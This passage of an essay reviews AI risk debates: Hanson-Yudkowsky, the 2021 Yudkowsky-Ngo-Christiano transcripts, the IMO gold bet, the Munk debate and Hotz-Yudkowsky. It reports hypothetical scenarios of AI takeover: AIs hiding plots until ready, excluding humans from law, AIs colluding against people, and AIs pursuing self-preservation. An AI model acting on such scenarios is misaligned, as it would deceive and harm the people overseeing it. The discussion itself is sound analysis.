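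Hanson had understood his opponent well on the main point. In *Wrapping Up*, three days before *What Core Argument?*, he had written that the sticking point was whether growth would be local. He thought this depended on how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture (its basic design) and how much from its content (the many small things it has learned), and on how quickly anyone could find powerful new ideas about architecture. Yudkowsky's list confirmed that he thought intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly deep insights. In it he also admitted that he had not yet said much about this on the blog, though it was his most important assumption and the two had been arguing for a month.

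Yudkowsky objected most strongly to Hanson's account of his aims. In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson had described him as telling a grand saga in which a few geniuses build a god that loves whatever they tell it to love. Yudkowsky answered that this did not represent his views "even poorly". He wanted an AI that would work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, and he thought its programmers should not give it their own values. Hanson replied that choosing this procedure would itself express the programmers' values, and that many people would see the attempt to take over the world as an act of war. Hanson had been wrong about what Yudkowsky wanted the AI to value, but his objection still applied because a few people would be choosing the procedure for everyone.

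Yudkowsky was more open about guessing. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he described the AI future he thought Hanson considered most likely, in which many specialised systems trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy takes off together. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if he had got this mostly or entirely wrong. But his guess was close to the picture Hanson gave four days later in *Wrapping Up*.

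Yudkowsky did less well at explaining where Hanson's view came from. In *True Sources of Disagreement* he complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that resembled people and cost less, but were no faster or smarter. Hanson replied that he had already discussed communities of faster emulations, and that any usable forecast has to leave out most details about minds. He also thought his approach covered redesigned minds, because economists have detailed models of how products improve, and better parts for minds would be one more product. Yudkowsky had found where the two approaches differed most, but he had mistaken a simplification in Hanson's models for a belief that minds would hardly change.

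Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson's demand for tested ideas was his real reason for disagreeing. Hanson had published his own model of economic growth with machine intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought its mathematics had no more support from experience than his own. Hanson answered that specialists in economic growth were the best judges of that. Yudkowsky was reluctant to trust them because all their experience was with humans. By this point they also disagreed about standards of evidence.

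Locality was a crux for how takeoff would go, but agreeing about it would not have settled how dangerous AI was. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be dangerous even if no AI outpaced the others, because the AIs together could still outpace humanity and agree to exclude people from the legal system. Hanson expected them to respect human property because they would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

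### The 2011 debate and Sotala's summary

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They agreed that humans outcompete every other animal but disagreed about why. Yudkowsky credited the architecture of the human brain, since other species had been around for millions of years longer and still could not compete. Hanson credited the culture that people had accumulated since they acquired language. He argued that if a group of humans with better-designed brains went off to live in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them by drawing on civilisation.

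Yudkowsky also guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from a system that could take off, and that perhaps only one or two of them were really important. Hanson wrote afterwards that powerful insights about architecture were quite rare. He credited recent successes in AI mainly to cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions.

Some readers could not find the core of the dispute. One complained on LessWrong that the two had mostly talked past each other, and asked whether anyone had summarised the key points. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, asked the writer Kaj Sotala for a summary and analysis in spring 2012. Sotala released a draft that November, and the final version takes up 57 pages of the book.

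A third party needed so much space because he had to piece together each argument before he could compare them. The main part of the book opens with Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's argument, then goes back five months to an essay in which Yudkowsky says that everything is coming out of order. That essay depends on the idea of an optimisation process, which he had not yet properly introduced on the blog. Many of the corrections that each man made to the other's account appear only in the comments. Still, the reader's complaint was too harsh, since Hanson had named the sticking point in December 2008 and Yudkowsky had confirmed his side of it within days.

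### Scoring the predictions in 2023

In 2023 another reader searched the book for predictions made in passing that could be checked against later events. Using a single text made it harder to select only the good guesses or only the bad ones. The reader mostly kept to claims that appeared more than once, and asked whether Hanson's view or Yudkowsky's would have left someone who believed it more surprised by what happened later.

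Yudkowsky did better on two of the clearer predictions. He had called Cyc, a project to type an enormous store of facts into a computer by hand, hopeless, while Hanson had thought it promising. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to arrive before emulations. Hanson did better on three. He had expected AI designs to converge, which would let developers share both what their systems had learned and improvements to the designs, and by 2023 much of the field used one kind of neural network, the transformer. On the third, computing power, Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability, but progress after 2012 relied on huge increases in computing power. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall.

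The debate left open how much an AI needs what people already know, the question closest to the two men's core intuitions. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view, because the program had not needed centuries of human expertise. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much accumulated knowledge. GPT-4, the most general system when the reviewer was writing, had learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. The reviewer thought neither man had made clear enough predictions to claim he had been right.

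Commenters objected most to the result on sharing. One argued that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, as one would expect on Yudkowsky's view. Others pointed out that developers can merge two models by averaging their internal settings only if the models began training in the same way. On computing power, one commenter suggested that later papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than later chips. Another thought the reviewer had credited Hanson with predictions Hanson would not have made, since his admiration for Cyc suggests that he expected people to build in knowledge and skills one by one.

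A harsher criticism was that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. That seems fair for the claims about sharing, which can be read in several ways, but not for those about Cyc, on which the two men had taken clearly opposite positions. The central claim was not scored, because by 2023 nobody had seen a sudden takeoff or ruled one out.

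The exercise also showed that people can misremember a dispute, including their own part in it. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer searched the book and could not find the remark. The reviewer, meanwhile, wrote that Hanson put the chance of AI doom at under 1 percent, then amended the text after commenters objected that Hanson had given a much higher figure for human extinction and might not count AIs replacing people as doom.

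### Liron Shapira's rehearsal

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and shares much of Yudkowsky's view, wanted his two-hour debate with Hanson in 2024 to be a sequel to Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He prepared by reading almost everything Hanson had written about AI doom and rehearsing Hanson's side in an elaborate Ideological Turing Test. He reported that he still couldn't quite anticipate Hanson's real answers. He said most of his guests have a few beliefs about the subject and work out the rest as they talk, but each of Hanson's claims rested on many others. Shapira doesn't mention any judges, so it is hard to say whether he would have passed a real test.

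In 2008, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's theory by sorting innovations into three levels. He put natural selection, "flesh brains with culture" and full AI at the top, and cells, sex, writing and science on the second level. In the transcript, Shapira made a revealing slip when he read the scheme back to Hanson. He left out "with culture", the words that expressed Hanson's core intuition, and put human brains alone at the top and culture on the second level. Hanson rejected the distinction because he saw no reason to rank culture below the evolution of DNA. In his view, humans had large brains for half a million years, and they stood out because their brains allowed culture to take off. Shapira thinks of culture as brains passing notes to each other, which a superintelligent AI could do without.

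Hanson and Shapira also watch different signs of progress. Hanson looks at the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and he found it quite plausible that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira looks at how many kinds of task AI can handle and how well. A self-driving car that outperforms human drivers in a whole city is major progress by Shapira's measure, but counts for little by Hanson's until drivers lose their jobs.

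Hanson also said that growth has depended more on the spread of innovations than on their invention. Shapira later replied that an innovation would spread inside a single giant AI in under a millisecond. This is a good reply because it relies on Hanson's own account of growth, though Hanson could still say, as he did in 2008, that one project would lack everyone else's discoveries.

Some viewers complained that the debate was more like an interview and that Shapira had failed to "nail" Hanson. Shapira accepted that he could have said more about his own position, but he had aimed to find the crux, and he thought he had found it. He thought of some of his best counterarguments only afterwards, when he spent five hours reviewing the debate and found he was listening about twice as closely.

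## The 2021 conversations of Yudkowsky with Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky had several long written conversations with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center. All three worked on making AI safe and thought it might cause a catastrophe, so they had far more in common than Yudkowsky and Hanson had in 2008. But Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic than the other two, and they wanted to find out why.

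Yudkowsky typed live with Ngo and Christiano, sometimes for hours, while colleagues read along and joined in. Soares, who facilitated the sessions with Ngo, suggested possible cruxes, called breaks, and stepped in when one man had not answered the other's question. Ngo wrote summaries, and Yudkowsky asked for careful changes to their wording. Participants could use terms such as "crux" and "Ideological Turing Test" without explaining them, and could correct each other within a minute. Yudkowsky's institute began publishing the transcripts that November.

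### Whether an abstraction predicts real systems

Ngo thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on two abstractions, recursive self-improvement and consequentialism. Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions for their outcomes, or "navigating a path through time". Both agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but they disagreed about how much one can infer from this about the years before such an AI exists.

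Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's early writing had focused on recursive self-improvement, but that by 2021 AI had made great progress without it, because companies had trained neural networks with far more computing power. He concluded that even a powerful abstraction becomes less useful when applied to the messy real world, and that this might also be true of consequentialism.

Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He thought he had been right about recursive self-improvement, but that it was the wrong subject to argue about because something else happened first. Similarly, a company's plan for handling a million users may be sound even if the company fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

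Ngo answered that this doesn't rescue the forecast. Anyone who uses an abstraction to predict the future also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and if that assumption is false, the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such assumptions. Ngo had found an important omission, since the argument from consequentialism to extinction needs this premise. But they still disagreed about whether it was true. Yudkowsky also expected surprises, but saw no reason to think one would make consequentialism in particular matter less.

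They also cleared up two misunderstandings. Ngo had treated recursive self-improvement as the centre of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said that Ngo tended to assume the points he'd had to argue at length, because other people had got stuck on them, were the ones that mattered most to him. He had also always meant self-improvement as one way AI could go far beyond human ability, not as a prediction of how it would. It is easy to mistake the claims a person defends most often for their core intuitions, because people defend the claims their critics attack, and critics may never attack a core intuition.

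The other misunderstanding was over the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said that people should be ready to use an unexpected miracle. Ngo took "miracle" to mean an event with almost no chance of happening, so he hadn't read this as practical advice. Yudkowsky put the chance that a miracle would save humanity at less than 10 percent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about how AI would think.

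### Why Yudkowsky would not simply state his model

Ngo next asked about utility, a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo would have to do homework to share his concept of it, and that he didn't know how to set that homework. One exercise might be to take an agent whose choices supposedly break the rules of expected utility, work out how to drain its money, and repeat this with a few dozen agents. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

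Yudkowsky thought that exercises were necessary because his confidence came from practice. He had often found a simple pattern and then seen it hold in cases that looked different. He feared that people without this experience would hear his claims about consequentialism as a slogan that fits any case, like blaming capitalism for everything wrong with the world. He wrote that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed". If he was right, his listeners lacked a skill as well as some premises, which made the inferential distance unusually hard to cross.

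But anyone with a pet theory could say the same, so Ngo asked what the theory had predicted. He wondered whether its successes in economics were important evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because minds that evolved to survive on the savanna had proved able to reach the moon. Apollo shows how widely an ability can generalise, but Yudkowsky was explaining a past event, which supports a theory less than a successful forecast would.

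In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how to continue if Yudkowsky shouldn't explain his model directly. Yudkowsky also had a safety reason for holding back, since publishing any correct idea he had about how to build general AI could help someone build it. If the idea was wrong, an argument based on it would be unsound.

Yudkowsky proposed looking for predictable changes of mind instead. Some forecasters estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who learned how such an AI really worked would trust the comparison less, whatever the details turned out to be. People who know how bodies and computers use energy, for instance, don't expect the two to use similar amounts. Someone who can predict which way their mind would change can change it now, without knowing the details.

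Ngo said he had found the leap from chimpanzees to humans fairly convincing as a model for AI until he studied the details. He then concluded that the leap owed much to a sudden change in culture, which AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky replied that an AI, unlike a brain, can run on more and more hardware. Ngo had also found that argument weaker on inspection, because in 2021 it was hard to improve a trained neural network's answers by giving it more computing power. Soares pointed out that Ngo wanted Yudkowsky to clarify his claim or back down from it. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to make the argument for the case Ngo cared about, partly because he didn't understand Ngo's exact model.

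Ngo's reply is a serious problem for the proposal, since either side can say that its opponent would come round after learning more.

At one point Ngo and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from much the same premise. Ngo argued that people would fill in whatever AI couldn't yet do, so its effects would grow smoothly. Yudkowsky already believed something similar, so he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could do without people entirely.

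### Gradual and sudden progress

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with 3 or 4 percent at the time, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world.

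On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a section-by-section response to the essay, and he and Christiano then argued until after midnight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His main objection was that 95 percent of a technology may not produce even 10 percent of its effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which he had also used in 2008: they are similar to humans but don't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Similarly, he argued, an AI that can hide most of its plotting will wait to act until it can hide all of it.

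Christiano's essay had answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected them for being useful, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every step. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had argued against Hanson, that the jump had still happened. That shows such jumps are possible, but it doesn't establish that engineers would miss all the profitable steps in between.

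Yudkowsky and Christiano each inferred things from the other's view that the other denied. According to Christiano's essay, people who expected a fast takeoff thought that economic growth would jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30, but Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until AI killed everyone. Christiano also thought that someone who believed in sudden jumps should expect AI products to go from worthless to hugely valuable. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would keep even excellent AI out of most industries. In his view, the company that ended the world might have a true self-driving car that was still awaiting approval. Christiano called this his main update from the conversation.

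Yudkowsky had as much trouble understanding Christiano's view. He asked whether Christiano's "prophecy" of weaker early systems had already come true, since AI could write a simple asteroids game and predict the shapes of proteins, and whether AI could therefore now take off suddenly. Christiano said no, and added that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had failed to understand him, wasn't trying to, or was being annoying for effect. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know what Christiano's viewpoint was. He had already written that he could not pass the author's Ideological Turing Test on one section of the essay.

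Christiano expected AI to first double the speed of AI research as a whole, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after three. He argued that if one system could take off in a day, then years earlier another could have taken off in a month, and that one would have done so first. He and Yudkowsky both expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, but disagreed mostly about what the world would look like beforehand.

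Christiano wanted to bet because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had caught people with views like his "flat-footed". They discussed the income from Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant. Christiano expected it to grow smoothly, but Yudkowsky said he himself had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. They also discussed whether the world economy would grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely and Yudkowsky doubted it, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world ended. Christiano concluded that if the two views made the same predictions in advance, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that events had supported his. That seems fair, although a view can be true even if it gives its holder nothing to bet on.

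### Bensinger's suggestion about secrets

The next day Yudkowsky tried to name the assumption behind the essay. He thought Christiano was imagining a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for valuable things that people could find out but that few know. In such a world, everyone can see which path leads to powerful AI and has already invested in it. Yudkowsky thought that new technologies often begin as odd prototypes that most investors have overlooked.

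In a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Bensinger suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how common secrets are. He thought they might also disagree about how much better people get at finding secrets as the secrets become more valuable. For example, he guessed that Yudkowsky would say the Wright brothers had known a secret, while Christiano would say that plenty of people could have invented the aeroplane but didn't bother because it wouldn't make them rich.

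Christiano replied that the brothers had known "a bit of stuff". His own view was that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it. Yudkowsky agreed that it often takes a lot of work, but said that this alone didn't distinguish their views. He said Christiano also had to assume, for example, that several parties would invest $10 billion before anyone invested $100 billion, and that the first $10 billion would already bring large benefits.

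Bensinger had come close to both men's core intuitions. Christiano's seems to have been that a crowded field leaves no easy fortunes to be made, and Yudkowsky's that it often does. Unlike most of their dispute, this is partly a question about the history of technology, but the history helps only if people agree on which cases resemble AI. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said that if one technology in 20 had made a sudden leap, he would start with a 5 percent chance that AI would do so and change that only for a specific reason. Bensinger thought there was such a reason, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans. He said that a person standing in a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Shah saw no reason to think that the brain was a different kind of thing from an ordinary neural network.

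### How the debate came across to Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, read the conversations and wrote comments to show how the debate came across to a reader. He said he had very probably misunderstood some things, "but that's the point". Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published the comments with Yudkowsky's replies.

He took the main crux to be whether there is a "pit of generality", meaning that an AI that gets close enough to general intelligence is bound to keep improving until it is catastrophically powerful. In his summary, either recursive self-improvement or simply training a bigger model could bring an AI that close.

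Yudkowsky said that this combined two separate claims. He was very confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go on to become superintelligent. He was much less sure how quickly ordinary scaling would bring an AI to that point. He and Tallinn agreed to call the approach to the threshold the "slide", the threshold itself the "edge" and what follows the "fall". Tallinn had also imagined that doom would come slowly, because a careful AI would maximise its chance of winning rather than its speed. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would be careful, but thought people would notice nothing until they all died within seconds of each other.

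Tallinn knew the subject well and sympathised with Yudkowsky, but he still merged a claim Yudkowsky held firmly with one Yudkowsky held loosely. A newcomer would probably do worse, and wouldn't have Yudkowsky there to reply.

### The mathematical olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement that events could settle before the end of the world. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems over two days.

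Christiano first put the chance at under 4 percent. A reader pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky doubled that. Christiano then looked through ten past contests, found that an AI would have a better chance on some of them than he had remembered, and raised his own figure. Christiano (2022) recorded the final wording in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold'", with 4 percent for solving the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025". After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated this as exactly 16 percent.

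Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried other questions first. Yudkowsky had named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much. He did expect such a training run eventually, but only after people had faced the main danger from AI.

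In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. OpenAI's model could spend hours reasoning. Yudkowsky was right when he told Ngo in 2021 that someone would probably invent better designs if existing ones couldn't make use of more computing power.

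Christiano conceded, according to a commenter on his post. He had said in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. Shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he wrote that AI's public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had overestimated how hard tasks were in a field he knew well. Yudkowsky, who had also thought a gold medal unlikely, though less so than Christiano had, doesn't seem to have published a similar account of how the result changed his views.

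The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's (16 percent against 8 percent), so by Bayes' rule it should double the odds someone gives to Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had given the two views equal credence would move from 50 to about 67 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent would move to about 18. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 84 divided by 92, and credence of 50 percent in Yudkowsky's view would have fallen only to about 48. Christiano's planned changes in odds were similar to the change after a gold. Going from 25 to 40 percent doubles the odds, and going from 30 to 50 percent slightly more than doubles them.

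Most onlookers should move less than this, because the calculation treats each man's quick guess as a consequence of his whole view. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the guesses reflect the views, and otherwise both views imply a 12 percent chance of gold. The two views' probabilities of gold are then 14 and 10 percent, the ratio is 1.4, and credence in Yudkowsky's view rises to about 58 percent. One commenter on Christiano's post thought even that was too much and suggested a ratio of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell people to double Yudkowsky's weight.

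The contest was also unusually easy. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) thought that no contest in the previous 20 years had included five problems as easy as these. This makes the medal weaker evidence of a sudden advance, but it does not excuse Christiano's forecast of 8 percent, which already allowed for a lucky set of problems.

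Christiano had also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in getting AI to prove theorems. Like Ehrlich's bet on the price of metals, this one was about something that neither side's view depended on.

### Ngo's proposal to inhabit the other view

Ngo later wrote that he found Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible, but not compelling enough to support so much of the argument. He thought that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes to high-level abstractions, that these differences were hard to pin down and even harder to resolve, and that further debate would probably run into them again. He suggested that it would be more productive to understand Yudkowsky's worldview from the inside, well enough to rederive its conclusions. Someone who did this might find new explanations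 for those conclusions, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

The discussion that followed gives some support to this. Yudkowsky often describes his "mainline", the course of events he most expects, and wants others to describe theirs. Shah, who spread his probability over many futures, objected that this sounded like keeping one hypothesis and ignoring the rest. Soares replied that people who reason about features of the future separately can combine incompatible ones, like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both odd and even. Working out one example in full would expose the mistake.

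Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold in every plausible future. When a hopeful scenario breaks one of them, Yudkowsky sees an obvious error, while others see one more scenario that is unlikely only in its details. If Christiano is right, the two sides could discuss scenarios for years without discussing the regularity. Rederiving Yudkowsky's conclusions might reveal the regularity, since nobody could reach those conclusions without it, and would be a more demanding test than the Ideological Turing Test.

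But the transcripts also show how much ordinary questions can achieve. Without having to inhabit Yudkowsky's view, Ngo learned in a few minutes what he meant by a miracle, and Christiano learned in one evening why he didn't expect hugely profitable AI to come out of nowhere. The proposal makes most sense for disagreements that remain after such questions, and few opponents have questioned each other for as long as these three did.

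Inhabiting a worldview could also mislead the person who tries it. After several months, they might accept its conclusions only because they had stopped applying the standards that once made them doubtful. One safeguard would be for Yudkowsky to also inhabit Christiano's view, which he had been unable to state. Another would be for people trying a worldview to predict its holder's answers to new questions before asking them, which Shapira couldn't quite do with Hanson. They should also be able to explain what they found in terms outsiders can check. Otherwise nobody, including them, could tell whether they had understood the view or only got used to it.

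## Public debates on AI risk and what audiences took from them

Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky could pause an argument to ask what a word meant. This is harder in a public debate, where each speaker has a few minutes and is trying to win over an audience. The audience often votes on who won before anyone has worked out what the two sides disagreed about.

### The Munk debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023 four scientists met in Toronto to debate the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so the audience couldn't decide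 by deferring to the experts.

Before the Munk Debate on AI, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. It is unknown how many people replied. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the video showed 61 percent for the motion and 39 percent against. The organisers later published a count of 64 to 36. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, because the side that gains votes wins even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

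### Five ways of talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides with Tegmark and Bengio, listed five ways the speakers had talked past each other. One was over whether to count people's efforts to prevent a disaster when judging the risk. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit the risk so that someone would solve it. Similarly, one person might say that fire doesn't threaten a city because it has a fire brigade, while another says the city needs a fire brigade because fire threatens it. Byrnes thought this caused only a little of the confusion.

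The speakers also drifted to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could turn into it, neither of which the motion mentions. Byrnes remarked that if a giant meteor were due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He criticised Bengio, whose side he shared, for coming close to conceding that the worry makes sense only if such AI is less than 20 years away. Bengio doesn't believe that. Before the debate, he told its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, in an interview for The Hub that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, and that work had to start now whether it was three years away or 30.

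Byrnes complained that both sides also chose words that made AI, or the people worried about it, seem good or bad in general. According to von Wendt, Mitchell repeatedly called her opponents' concerns unscientific and compared them to science fiction. Tegmark was polite on stage, but he had told Griffiths that the sceptics reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who refuse to believe in an approaching comet.

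All four speakers and Griffiths drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions. Byrnes, for example, thinks the risk is very large, but at the time he mildly opposed a proposed ban on training very large models.

Finally, Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that by this reasoning every problem distracts from every other. One of his readers objected that public attention is limited, so it matters which problems get it. That is a fair objection, but Mitchell's argument is about what people should discuss, and it could be right even if the motion were true. Byrnes also pointed out that whether someone considers an AI catastrophe a distraction depends on whether they put its chance at 10 percent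 or practically zero.

### What LeCun's and Mitchell's views rest on

Byrnes traced most of his disagreement with LeCun to a technical claim. LeCun thinks he knows, in outline, how to build human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests, and he expects that if LeCun came to agree, many of LeCun's other arguments would fail. For example, LeCun says that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people who have it, but this plan can't work if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI that obeys.

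LeCun's interview with Griffiths partly supports this. He said he wasn't worried because he had a potential solution, though nobody had built it and he didn't know whether it would work. But he spent more of the interview on engineering in general. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared asking for it in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could be switched off, and improve them step by step. He also expected that people would not build such machines if nobody could make them safe, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets.

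Someone who believes all this could lose confidence in his own design and still expect things to go well. LeCun's core intuition seems to be that people keep control of a machine because they build it gradually and can stop, which is close to Colin's view about boilers and airliners. Byrnes came closer to describing this intuition in a later comment, where he wrote that LeCun expects the ordinary behaviour of people and institutions to prevent extinction. He also said there that LeCun considers the problem really easy, but LeCun had told Griffiths that it would be "a difficult, arduous engineering project".

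LeCun misread his opponents in turn. He argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, since orangutans are clever but have no such desire, and the smartest people usually aren't the ones who want to lead. Bengio's argument doesn't depend on that desire, so these examples don't answer it. Like Ruth, he thinks almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running, and he told Griffiths that it might then need to control its surroundings too. LeCun might reply that engineers can build in limits on this.

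LeCun also told Griffiths, in agreement with the concerned side, that the language models of 2023 were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if companies scaled them up to human level. He wasn't worried because he didn't believe scaling would get them that far, and he bet that better designs would replace them within five years. Part of his confidence therefore depended on a forecast about which technology would succeed, and listeners who heard only that AI would be safe missed this condition.

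Byrnes listed four propositions that he would try to persuade Mitchell of. The first was that nobody should be 99 percent sure that an advance in AI is more than 30 years away. The second was that 30 years is within the foreseeable future, as it is for anyone who plans for retirement. The third was that an AI could have the common sense to know what people want without caring about it, as some human sociopaths do. The fourth was that something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, everyone would take seriously the risk that the aliens would wipe us out, though nobody could calculate the odds.

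Some of this fits what Mitchell told Griffiths. She said that AI systems were tools with no desires, that she saw no evidence that they would soon replace people in every part of life, and that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years. She said little about the decades in between, which Byrnes wanted to discuss.

But Byrnes left out the reason she gave most directly. Mitchell thinks society, its institutions and its technologies form layers of protection against sudden shocks, and she told Griffiths that this was why she did not expect AI to be an existential threat. She dismissed the danger from people misusing AI, the only scenario she found at all plausible, for the same reason. Byrnes could persuade her of all four propositions without changing this belief. Later progress, such as the olympiad gold medals of 2025, weakens her doubts about what AI will be able to do, but it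 is much less relevant to how resilient societies are. The omission may not be entirely Byrnes's fault, since he was responding to what she said on stage, where she may have said less about resilience.

### George Hotz and the prisoner's dilemma

In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes on YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. Hotz agreed that AI could improve itself, that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity would mean trouble. But he denied that an AI could suddenly become that powerful inside a data centre and kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots, which he called an extraordinary claim. Yudkowsky answered that his case didn't depend on such speed, only on a large enough gap between AI and people, and he asked how large a gap Hotz would consider fatal.

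After almost an hour and a half, Hotz announced that they had found the whole crux, which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more points (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. Because the game is played only once, neither player can punish the other for defecting in a later round, as they could if they expected to play again.

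Hotz thought that AIs would be unable to solve the prisoner's dilemma and would fight one another instead of uniting against people. Yudkowsky thought they would be clever enough to solve it and would gain a great deal by doing so. His institute had published a partial solution, in which each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. Hotz wrote the next day on his blog, geohot, that showing his source code to someone he was negotiating with was the last thing he would do. He was 99 percent sure that complex systems in the real world could not solve the game. An AI would also need some way to check that its rival was really running the code it had shown.

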